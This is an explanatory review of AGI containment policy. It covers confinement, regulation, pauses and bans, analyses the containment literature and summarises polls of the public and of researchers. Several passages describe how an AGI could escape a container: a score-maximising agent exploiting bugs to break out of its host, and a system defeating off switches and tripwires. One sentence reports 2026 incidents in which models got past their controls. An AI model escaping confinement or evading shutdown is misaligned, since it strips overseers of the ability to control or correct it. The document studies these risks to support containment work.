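# Containing artificial general intelligence: strict regulation, delay and bans

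## What containment of AGI means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, planning, programming and scientific research. Containment of AGI means keeping such a system, or the work that could produce it, under human control. Some advocates want technical barriers around the system, others want laws that bind the companies building it, and others want development to stop, temporarily or permanently.

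All of them hope to avoid an outcome that specialists call loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes its definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Under this definition, one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A program that misbehaves until an engineer switches it off does not qualify, even if the fault is serious, because the engineer could readily regain control.

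### The systems and the words for them

Today's most capable AI is general-purpose, meaning one system can write text and code and carry out actions on a computer. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers make such a system. They start with a network of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, or weights. During pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with narrower data and with rewards for good outputs. Finally, they combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, filters and web access, and release the result. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

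A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to Inside Privacy's article *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Running a trained model is called inference, and it requires additional computing power.

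Definitions of AGI differ. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) defines it as AI that performs comparably to humans at most cognitive tasks. *The Coming Wave* (Suleyman and Bhaskar, 2023) defines it as AI that performs better than the smartest humans at all cognitive tasks. A system could meet the first definition long before it met the second, and two people could then disagree about whether AGI existed even if they agreed on all the facts.

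Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that far exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Most current proposals for a ban name ASI, not AGI, but their wording can blur the difference. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one such bill in the US Congress in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, defines ASI as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI. *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, in The Standard, reports a narrower definition, under which AI must surpass people across most fields. Both versions also include any system able to bring about humanity's disempowerment, however it performs on other tasks.

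Alignment means making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Babcock and colleagues mention two approaches. Value learning means programming the system to learn what humans value and to further it. Corrigibility means programming it to help its developers find and fix its faults, or at least not to resist them. They think an AGI with both properties would not need containing, but experience with software suggests that developers are very unlikely to get this right on the first try. Containment is therefore partly insurance against failed alignment.

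### Two senses of containment

In computer science, containment has meant barriers around one system. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) asks how to build a container in which researchers can safely test an AGI whose motivations and capabilities they do not know. It gives the example of an AGI trained to get a high score at Super Mario Brothers. The AGI explores the game thoroughly and finds bugs, as human players have done. One bug lets it run its own code inside the game machine and set the score to the largest number the game can hold. If a still higher score is possible, the AGI next exploits a weakness in the computer that hosts the game, and it is then running on an ordinary server, perhaps with a route to the internet. It breaks out of these two restricted environments because its developers rewarded a high score and breaking out raises the score,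 not because anyone designed it to be hostile.

An AGI that understood its situation could also find ways around an off switch, so the three researchers do not think a switch will always be enough. They also point out that developers test a system to learn whether it is safe, but testing a sufficiently able system may itself be dangerous. The container is meant to make the test safe and its results trustworthy. In their 2017 paper, Babcock and colleagues treat "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" as the same thing. They agree with critics that it is no long-term solution, but want to use it to develop and test systems with more robust safety properties. "Confinement" is the most convenient name for this technical part because it leaves "containment" free for the whole policy.

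The best-known source for the wider sense is *The Coming Wave*, by Mustafa Suleyman and Bhaskar. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI. *The Coming Wave* defines containment as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies." This definition covers a whole technology and everyone who might develop or use it. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an extract from the book, Suleyman (2023) describes containment as an interlocking set of technical, social and legal mechanisms. He warns against picturing a magic box that seals a technology away, except in extreme cases such as rogue malware or pathogens, and prefers the image of guardrails at many levels.

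Suleyman also lists questions for judging how hard a technology is to contain, including whether it has many uses, is software rather than a physical object, is getting cheaper, can run without human oversight, and gives a country a large strategic advantage. AI is hard to contain by most of these criteria. It is easier to contain by one other criterion, whether scarce resources constrain its development, because the chips depend on specialised and highly concentrated materials, machines and knowledge, but Suleyman expects this to help only in the near term. He thinks regulation is essential but insufficient, partly because it does not remove countries' strategic reasons for wanting the technology. The definition describes something Suleyman and Bhaskar hope for more than something that exists, since their book opens with a chapter headed "Containment Is Not Possible" and has a later one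 headed "Containment Must Be Possible".

Containment in one sense can exist without containment in the other. A laboratory might confine its own model perfectly in a society that has no way to make other laboratories do the same, and a government might run a strict licensing system but leave every technical question to the licence holders. Pittman and Soboleski (2018), in *A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment*, use the word for both. They describe containment as "strict regulation and control" and include ethical, moral and legal considerations, although most of their paper is about software and digital environments. Readers therefore need to check which sense a writer means when the writer says that containment will fail or is too costly.

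### Four policies

The easiest way to compare the policies is to follow one imagined company, Larkfield, through them. Larkfield has just finished training a model more capable than any it has released. It wants to test the model, sell it, and start training a successor.

The mildest policy is to confine the system and continue development. Larkfield runs the model behind barriers, monitors it and keeps the ability to shut it down. If the tests satisfy Larkfield, it releases the model and starts on the next. Larkfield needs no outsider's agreement, and it decides how strict the confinement is. Babcock and colleagues call a mechanism light if it takes about as much effort as using a software library, medium if it noticeably compromises performance or ease of development, and heavy if it severely hinders the work. An accessible off button is light. Restricting the system to answering a few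 multiple-choice questions is heavy, and makes the system much less useful. In 2016 they judged the existing proposals too burdensome for competitive projects to adopt. A company that chooses its own barriers has a reason to choose light ones when rivals are close behind.

Under strict regulation, Larkfield may still do all three things it wants, but only on conditions that someone else sets and checks. The Sanders–Casar bill includes a version of this. A company would need authorisation from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to develop or distribute an advanced model, and separate approval to deploy it, Tom's Guide reports in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could inspect the model before release, and could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or rendered inoperative. Confinement remains part of such a regime, and a regulator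 can demand evidence for it, such as a safety case, which Bengio and colleagues define as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

A delay, or pause, stops Larkfield for a while, but what has to stop depends on the text. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes a 2023 open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. On those terms Larkfield could not start training its next model, but it could still sell the one it had already trained. The pause in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill goes much further. On The Standard's account, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune advanced systems, and could not deploy unreleased ones. Larkfield could not release its new model or, if the rule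 is read literally, even retrain it to correct a fault.

The two pauses also end differently. The letter set a minimum period, while the bill would keep the pause in place until the new department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. That could take a few months or many years, and if the conditions were never met, the pause would be permanent.

A ban offers no licence and has no end date. Larkfield may not develop, deploy, acquire or distribute any system the ban covers, and whether it covers the company's new model depends on the definition of ASI. If a system need only "match or exceed" human abilities, the model may already be unlawful. Senator Sanders's bill would create an agency to oversee the destruction of any ASI, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. If a system must surpass people across most fields, Larkfield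 can perhaps keep the model but must give up its successor. A ban on ASI can therefore affect fewer systems than a pause on all advanced AI, even though it lasts longer.

Some proposals fall between a delay and a ban. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, joined other technology leaders in calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quoted the call in a draft bill. The call includes conditions for lifting the prohibition, as a pause would, but no plan for meeting them and no presumption that anyone will, so it is closer to a ban.

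The order of strictness is rough, since a demanding licence can burden a company more than a short pause. The policies can also be combined, and the Sanders–Casar bill includes three of the four. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would permanently ban ASI, temporarily pause the most advanced systems, and require federal approval before deployment once the pause ends.

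### Technical, legal and ethical conditions

The technical condition for containment is that people can limit what a system reaches and affects. Isolation cuts the system's connections to the outside, and limits on output restrict what it can tell or send to anyone. Monitoring gives operators a reliable record of what the system did, and shutdown lets them end the run. A tripwire combines monitoring and shutdown by automatically halting the system if it goes somewhere or does something it should not. Babcock and colleagues point out that a tripwire works only if the system cannot remove it or inspect it in detail.

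None of these measures is enough on its own. Disconnecting a computer from the internet, for example, does not protect test results from tampering. In 2017 Babcock and colleagues found that, in every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined, researchers had discovered critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They therefore proposed several different kinds of protective layer, so that one flaw would not compromise the whole container. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since got past their controls, in incidents that came to light in 2026.

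The legal condition is that rules settle who may build what, and who checks. Such rules commonly use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The House bill sets it at 10²⁵ operations and would have the head of the new department adjust it every year. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when no one can yet test what the model will do. But training compute is an imperfect guide to capability. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from making models larger. A rule that counts only the operations in the first big training run may therefore not cover a model that becomes dangerous later. Someone other than the developer also has to be able to verify the count, because otherwise the rule depends on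 companies reporting it honestly.

The ethical condition concerns who may decide and who bears the harm. The demand for public buy-in is an example, because scientists could agree that a company can build superintelligence safely without the public having consented to it. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) asks who should assess how certain we are of keeping control. He leads a team that is building a form of superintelligence, so he has an evident interest in the answer. Who should bear the harm is no easier to settle. If Larkfield goes ahead, people who never heard of the company share the risk, but if a government holds it back, some patients may wait longer for a better diagnosis. Suleyman and Bhaskar call this the dilemma, in which both new technologies and their absence may lead to catastrophe.

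Pittman and Soboleski claimed in 2018 that the containment literature has a single preference among such policies, which is to delay or ban AI development so that humans win and AGI loses. The following sections examine whether that preference exists and whether the reasons for it are sound.

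## What the containment literature recommends

Pittman and Soboleski, researchers at Capitol Technology University in Maryland, wanted to give the field a common vocabulary, not to learn which policies containment researchers favour. They noted that researchers were unsure how AGI containment ought to work, and suspected that a lack of agreed basic terms was a cause. Their remedy was an ontology, which in computer science means a formal list of a field's concepts and the relations between them.

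Pittman and Soboleski built their ontology by collecting academic literature on AGI containment, choosing candidate concepts from its keywords, and inferring relationships between the concepts from how often the keywords appeared. The ontology has 32 entries on five levels. The top level contains humans, AGI and the "cyber world", the digital environment in which both act. The levels below contain classes (several humans make a society, several AGIs a swarm), attributes such as autonomy and intelligence, and relationships such as attack and defence. They left checking and refining the ontology for later.

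Keyword frequency shows what authors write about but not what they recommend, because an author who argues against a ban may use the word as often as one who argues for it. Pittman and Soboleski do not say how many texts they collected, and they give no tally of recommendations. Their claim that the literature shows "a singular preference toward delaying or banning AI advancements altogether" appears in the background to their study, before they describe the method, and they do not present it as a result. They say the aim is a zero-sum outcome, in which whatever humans gain, AGI must lose. They support the claim with one citation, to the 2017 containment guidelines by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy.

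A ban on building AGI would also be hard to fit into their ontology, because it would have to work before any AGI existed. They describe containment as an active relationship between agents, which begins only when the agents exist and one of them has violated a policy.

### What Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy ask for

The 2017 guidelines, in which Babcock and colleagues present containers as a means of testing AGI, contain no call to delay or ban AI.

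Babcock and colleagues come closest to discussing delay when they explain why containment research is urgent. They argue that human-level AGI may arrive sooner than people expect, since eminent scientists have been badly wrong about technology before. Ernest Rutherford, for example, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. Although the same argument could be used to support slowing AI research, they conclude that containment research should speed up. Secure software needs years of review by independent experts, and some improvements would require changes to the next generation of ordinary software, so researchers who wait until AGI looks imminent will start too late.

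They also try hard to make containers convenient, because they worry that AI researchers will reject a container that does not work with their usual tools, or will disable part of it to get around a limitation. They want container developers to work with leading machine-learning researchers, find out what software they use, and interfere with it no more than necessary. The container should support computing across many machines and on graphics processors, because AI research depends on both. This effort to accommodate researchers suggests that the aim is not to hold AI back.

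The guidelines are based on the assumption that developers compete. Babcock and colleagues expect that heavy containment, such as running an AGI entirely in encrypted form or putting its data centre somewhere very hard to reach, would make a competitive project fall behind. They hope that responsible researchers will accept medium measures, which keep costs within the same order of magnitude. These include stopping the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, and outside supervision in real time, with drills to test the supervisors.

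Their earlier paper is equally remote from a ban. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues listed six things a container must do:

- block unintended channels of communication
- protect the logs from tampering
- support reliable tripwires
- make every run reproducible
- allow a complete reset of the hardware
- keep simultaneous tests from communicating with one another

They then proposed five projects, all technical. In one, a security researcher would take the place of an AGI inside a mock container and see how far he or she could get. They thought AI research at that time needed no more than light containment and was unlikely to adopt anything stricter.

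Babcock and colleagues do not conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence yet, although a reader who accepts two of their premises might well do so. They write that there is no reason to think existing sandboxing products could hold a smarter-than-human intelligence, or ever will. They also think competitive projects will not accept the heavy measures that a superintelligence would require. But they expect their layered container to reduce the risk of escape substantially, and they say an AGI that had correctly learned human values could help people flourish.

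Pittman soon described the literature differently. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby, 2018) reports a consensus that those who have decided to pursue AGI need to develop safety and trust mechanisms along with it, which presupposes that development continues. The paper cites both Babcock papers and does not repeat the claim about delay and bans.

Pittman and colleagues criticise containment mechanisms for stovepiping, in which people build the parts of a system separately and never integrate them. The parts then share no information, and each leaves gaps that no other part covers. Pittman and colleagues fear that an AGI could escape through these gaps. They suggest using a narrow AI as a gatekeeper, modelled on the generative adversarial network, in which one program produces fakes, another tries to detect them, and both improve. The warning is sensible, but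 the evidence for it is indirect. Their three examples are attacks on voice assistants, attacks on image classifiers, and a program that searches websites for security holes, none of which involves a container for AI. The overlapping layers that Babcock and colleagues had already proposed also partly address the problem.

### Three complaints about the literature

Pittman and Soboleski had other objections to containment research, which could be right even though their claim about bans is wrong. They complained that researchers use too many definitions, think about the dangers of AGI as if it were a kind of person, and concentrate on avoidance.

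They are right about definitions. Babcock and colleagues require only roughly human performance of an AGI, while Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby expect it to have abilities beyond those of any human and a true non-human consciousness. A container for the first kind of system might be useless for the second. Pittman and Soboleski are also inconsistent about containment, which they describe broadly at first but place only in the cyber world in their ontology. This may help explain the mistake. A reader who takes "containment" to mean strict regulation and then opens a paper about sandboxes could easily credit software engineers with a policy they never proposed.

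The complaint about anthropomorphism is weaker. Pittman and Soboleski say that containment rests on the assumption that AGI will harm humans intentionally, and one of the works they cite for this is *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy (2014). But *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* says that AGIs could threaten humanity without being malevolent or hostile, because indifference to human survival could be enough. Sotala and Yampolskiy reason that surviving and having more resources help with almost any goal, so an AGI with a harmless goal might copy itself, break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. This argument assumes that the system is good at pursuing goals, not that it has human emotions.

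Some of the language in the field can fairly be called anthropomorphic. Babcock and colleagues write about what an AGI would "want", and they borrow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers", which includes strategy and social manipulation. In their Super Mario example, though, "wanting" amounts to choosing whatever actions raise the score. Pittman and Soboleski also write of AGI "becoming *aware*", which is at least as anthropomorphic.

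On avoidance, they rely on the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argued in 2016 that solutions to the problems of AGI are as conceivable as AGI itself. He held that people who can build a superintelligent machine will also be able to deal with the trouble it causes, and that society will get better at handling AI as it becomes common. The argument also assumes that the solutions come in time and that early mistakes are survivable. Babcock and colleagues doubt the second assumption, since an unfriendly or badly faulty AI that escaped could do immense damage and leave no second chance. If Agar is right, there is a reason not to give up on AGI in advance. This counts against a ban, but hardly against containers, since they are one of the solutions people might devise.

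### Eight texts compared

Broader reviews and later proposals are better evidence of what the literature recommends than one wrong citation. They fall under the four policies in the previous section, which range from confinement to a ban.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey is the most useful of the early texts because it aims to cover every kind of response. They divide the proposals into three classes. Societal proposals, such as regulation, change what people do. External constraints, such as confinement, limit an AGI from outside. Internal design aims to make an AGI safe through how it works. The proposals they find most promising for the medium term are regulation, AGI confinement, merging humans with machines, "Oracle AI" (a system that only answers questions), and deliberate weaknesses in a system's motivation. For the long term they favour value learning and AGI with a human-like architecture,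 and they do not list a ban for either period.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also state that any policy must ensure that most or nearly all AGIs are either safe or unable to do considerable harm. Confining an AGI in one laboratory cannot meet this condition alone, which is a reason to combine confinement with regulation, as they do, and could also be a reason for a ban. They recognize that any restriction would face major obstacles. Businesses automate work because machines are cheaper, faster or more accurate, and a system that could learn many jobs without costly re-engineering would strengthen this incentive.

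Everitt, Lea and Hutter covered the field again four years later in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). They discuss confinement only briefly, near the end of a long chapter on safe design. They think keeping a highly intelligent AGI in its "box" may be infeasible, but that boxing may still be useful for more limited systems. For the second point, they cite the same 2017 guidelines that Pittman and Soboleski cited for a preference for bans.

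Everitt and colleagues found that the researchers they reviewed disagreed about regulation. Some wanted a global regulatory body, while others feared that rules would limit the benefits of AI and preferred public funding for safety research. Seth Baum worried that rules imposed from outside would backfire because AI researchers would look for ways around them. He preferred measures that make researchers want to build safe AI, such as social norms, public commitments, and less talk of a race that someone can win. Neither a pause nor a ban is among the recommendations covered in the review, which was published in May 2018. This suggests that the literature had no shared preference for either at the time.

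Everitt and colleagues describe a technical form of delay. Suppose a system's rewards always lie between −1 and 0, and ceasing to exist counts as 0. No outcome can then score higher than shutting down. A system that cannot work out how to shut itself down will keep working, but a more intelligent one may do so. They mention this as a possible tripwire that could prevent superintelligence from arriving before people are ready. The result comes from a mathematical model of an ideal agent, and developers would have to choose to build systems this way, so it is no substitute for a rule that binds everyone.

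The later review *Advanced AI Governance*, by Matthijs Maas, is more about policy than engineering. It lists temporary and permanent pauses among the proposals, alongside licensing, safety practices inside laboratories, controls on the inputs to AI, and new national and international institutions. Maas also shows who could call a halt: a company's board with the authority to pause research, several companies that agree to pause together if their systems fail certain tests, scientists who declare a moratorium, or a legislature that passes a ban. He warns that including a work does not mean he endorses it, so the review is good evidence that people discuss pauses and bans seriously, but not that they prefer them.

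Of the eight texts, only *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for a ban. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. He wants governments to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence, mainly by capping the computing power that developers may use. He accepts that humanity may one day decide to build such systems, but only deliberately and after it has the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely. Since he sets no date and does not assume that day will come, his proposal is closer to a ban than to a pause.

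Even Aguirre would prohibit only AGI, which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would still allow systems that are extremely good at one kind of work, or that are general but under constant human oversight. He calls such systems "Tool AI" and expects them to transform medicine, science and education. His proposal also includes strict regulation, since the more powerful of these systems would need safety guarantees before development and deployment. Weaker ones would face lighter rules.

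| Text | On confinement | Policy it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014) | Among the most promising measures for the medium term | Confinement and strict regulation, with other measures |
| Babcock and colleagues (2016) | Needed for safe and trustworthy tests | Confinement while development continues |
| Babcock and colleagues (2017) | A tool for developing safer AGI, not a long-term solution | Confinement while development continues |
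| Pittman and Soboleski (2018) | Lacks a common vocabulary | None of the four; offers an ontology |
| Pittman and colleagues (2018) | Separate mechanisms leave gaps | Confinement, with better integration |
| Everitt and colleagues (2018) | May fail for highly intelligent AGI, may help with limited systems | None of its own; reviews arguments for and against regulation |
| *Advanced AI Governance* (2023) | Not its main subject | None of its own; lists licensing, pauses and bans among many options |
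| Aguirre (2025) | Superhuman AGI would be inherently uncontrollable | Ban on AGI and superintelligence, strict regulation of other powerful systems |

This section draws on eight selected texts rather than a systematic count, so it cannot show how common each recommendation is. Two of the texts share three authors, two others share a lead author, and none was written to oppose a pause. The texts are still enough to refute the claim that the literature has a single preference, because that takes only one clear exception and there are several.

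### Why the later proposals go further

None of the six texts from 2014 to 2018 recommends delay or a ban. Both proposals have become prominent since 2023. Examples include that year's open letter, the call by Hinton, Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence, and the Sanders–Casar bill. Three changes in the arguments probably explain much of this shift.

The most obvious reason that delay became more attractive is that people came to expect AGI sooner. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote of AGI in the next twenty to one hundred years. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues thought it could be many decades before an AGI was capable enough to cause concern. The surveys of researchers that Everitt and colleagues collected gave median dates between 2040 and 2061. In March 2025 Aguirre cited forecasters who gave a 25% probability to AGI, by some definition, within one to two years, and 50% within two to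 five. Recommending a research programme is reasonable if there are decades to complete it. If there are only a few years, the research may not be finished in time, and delay starts to look attractive even to authors who would rather rely on technical safety.

The proposals also have a different audience. Babcock and colleagues wrote for AI researchers and hoped to persuade them to use a container. Everitt and colleagues observed in 2018 that public policy on AGI arguably did not exist, since governments seldom treated AGI separately from AI in general. By 2025 Aguirre could name the companies trying to build AGI and describe investments of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He addresses governments and the public, and asks for measures that only governments can take.

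The last change concerns what would make AGI acceptable. Babcock and colleagues treat the problem as a technical one that successful alignment would solve. Aguirre thinks many of the dangers would remain even if AGI were aligned. A few companies could take over much of the economy, and rival states might go to war to stop one another from getting a decisive advantage. If he is right, solving alignment would not be a sufficient reason to lift a ban.

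Aguirre also fits the other half of Pittman and Soboleski's description much better than the paper they cited. He describes a contest that one side must lose. He writes that if the race continues, AI itself will win, and that the future would belong to it even if it treated people well.

His alternative faces an older objection. In 2018, Everitt and colleagues reported a worry, shared by Bostrom and the writer Gwern, that people will not be content with tools. An AI is more useful the more tasks it can take over, so developers, especially those with competitors, have a strong incentive to make specialised tools more general and autonomous. Several tools working together might also come to behave like an agent. Aguirre would change the incentives by law. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while those who kept to limited and controllable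 systems would have some protection from liability. Whether this would work depends on how reliably a court or regulator could tell a powerful tool from an AGI, and the two may differ only in degree.

The earlier and later texts may differ partly because they are different kinds of writing. Babcock and colleagues wrote technical papers, in which a demand for legislation would have been out of place, and Aguirre wrote a political essay. An engineer can work on containers and also support a ban, so the absence of such a demand from a technical paper is weak evidence about the writers' opinions on policy. It is still good evidence that the paper does not support the claim made about it.

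The answer also depends on what counts as containment literature. If the term covers only work on technical barriers, the texts here favour confinement while development continues, and none recommends delay or a ban. If it covers the whole policy of keeping AGI under human control, the literature includes support for bans but also more disagreement. It then includes Aguirre, who writes of the "longer-term containment" of AI through international agreements, but also Sotala and Yampolskiy, who combine regulation with technical measures, and Suleyman, who wants guardrails at many levels.

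Anyone doing a proper count would first have to settle this definition, then separate authors who recommend a ban from those who only discuss one. They would also have to find the texts. Maas included academic articles, reports, books and online forums in his review, but still estimated that it captured at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions.

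## What researchers, AI company staff and the public say they prefer

There is no consensus in the literature on delaying or banning AGI, but there may be one among researchers, AI company staff or the public. Opinion polls, surveys of researchers and open letters measure different things, although commentators often quote them side by side as if they were equivalent. A poll estimates what a whole population thinks, a survey of researchers describes the views of those who chose to answer, and an open letter only lists people who were willing to sign it.

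### Polls of the public

How well a poll represents a country depends on how the pollster finds respondents. For a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random, usually by drawing home addresses, so that nearly every adult has a known chance of taking part. NORC and Ipsos recruit their panels this way. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a poll by NORC and the Associated Press. YouGov, which ran the poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, relies on volunteers who join its panel and weights their answers to match the population. Weighting can correct for differences in age or education, but not for everything else that makes a person volunteer.

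Sponsors also choose the questions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, commissioned the most detailed poll on the subject and summarised it in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The polling firm, Bryson Gillette, reached people by text message and through an online panel, and describes them as randomly selected. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about the Sanders–Casar bill, and Common Dreams reported the results in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a more general question about regulation.

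| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it down; very few want a complete stop |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support for a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
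| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 US adult citizens | How much has government done to regulate AI? | 65% too little |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Support for an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% support |
| Bryson Gillette, same poll | Same | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never, 34% only once it is safe and controllable |

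These polls are good evidence that most Americans want AI development to be slower or more tightly regulated, but weaker evidence that they support any particular policy. Someone who told AP-NORC that AI is developing "too fast" might want a licensing system, a pause, or no government action.

The two other polls from September 2026 show how much the wording matters. Data for Progress described a proposal that combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, and 68% of likely voters supported it. YouGov asked about AI as a whole, and very few adults wanted to stop it completely. That difference explains part of the gap, since a person can want to keep medical AI and still want nobody to build a superintelligence. But the answer options also differed. Data for Progress let people support or oppose the proposal, so anyone who would have preferred a slowdown had to choose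 between the proposal and nothing. It also asked about the pause and the ban together, so the result doesn't show how many supporters wanted only one of them.

Bryson Gillette's poll has a similar problem. Respondents rated each approach to AI separately and could support more than one. "Slow, heavily regulated" development got 73% and an immediate pause got 64%, so at least 37% supported both. The two can be compatible, because slow development could follow a pause, but the 64% is not the share who prefer a pause to regulation. Some respondents probably tended to agree with whatever the pollster proposed. Among those who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, although heavily regulated development was their most popular option.

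The question on superhuman AI is more informative because it made people choose one position, but a summary of the answers can still mislead. In the Future of Life Institute's press release, its president Max Tegmark said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", because only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. But 16% supported either that or development through normal business processes, so the 95% includes roughly one adult in ten who would let companies develop superhuman AI as they would any other product. It also includes the 16% who had no clear position.

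Pollsters can also choose whether to mention competition with China. Most people in the CBS News poll thought that the US had to develop AI faster than China, which is hard to reconcile with a pause by the US alone. Yet when the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, put the case for beating China in five different ways in 2023, a majority rejected it every time, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. In that poll of 1,118 Americans, 63% said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. The results suggest that many people want both safety and an American lead, and have not had to decide which they would give up. In Gallup's research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, Americans similarly favoured US progress in AI, and majorities also favoured government regulation, independent testing and cooperation with other countries.

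*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI development and support for banning it on separate scales. Each scale averages three answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The scale for slowing covers public campaigns and government regulation. The scale for banning covers AGI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI. Because the answers are averaged, a person who objects only to sentient AI could get the same score as one who objects only to AGI.

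### Surveys of researchers

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the series the largest and longest-running of its kind. The group collected answers for its latest round in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026.

AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower", the answer closest to a pause, rose from 5% in the previous round to 9%. These answers do not measure support for a law, since someone could welcome a slowdown and still distrust any government to impose it.

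AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (10%). It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The share of researchers who want a slower pace would be about 93% if everyone who ignored the invitation wanted one, and about 3% if none did. Neither extreme is plausible, and most groups of researchers responded at similar rates in the 2023 round, which is somewhat reassuring. But the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its names.

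The answers also predate the events of 2026. The news site Cybernews ran a newer but much smaller survey, questioning 103 authors of AI research online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping, apparently in the same survey. If it is the same survey, more than one in ten wanted a stop. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points. The increase since 2024 may be real, but Cybernews also recruited differently and asked specifically about the most advanced systems.

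For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about timelines and how to govern it. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that progress would become explosive. Some participants thought certain remedies could make matters worse.

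Researchers agree much more readily on a conditional pause. *Coordinated Pausing* cites an earlier survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought AGI companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. With so few respondents, the exact percentage means little. The condition accounts for much of the agreement, because people can agree to stop at "sufficiently dangerous" while disagreeing about whether any existing model qualifies.

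### Forecasts of risk

Campaigners often cite a different result from the AI Impacts survey. Researchers gave a median probability of 10%, up from 5% in 2023, that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean was about 18%. These are estimates of danger and don't directly imply what anyone should do.

When AI Impacts combined three versions of its survey's risk question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but only 34% preferred slower progress. Many researchers must therefore see at least a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe and still not want AI to slow down. They might expect the benefits to outweigh the danger, or think that a slowdown would not reduce it.

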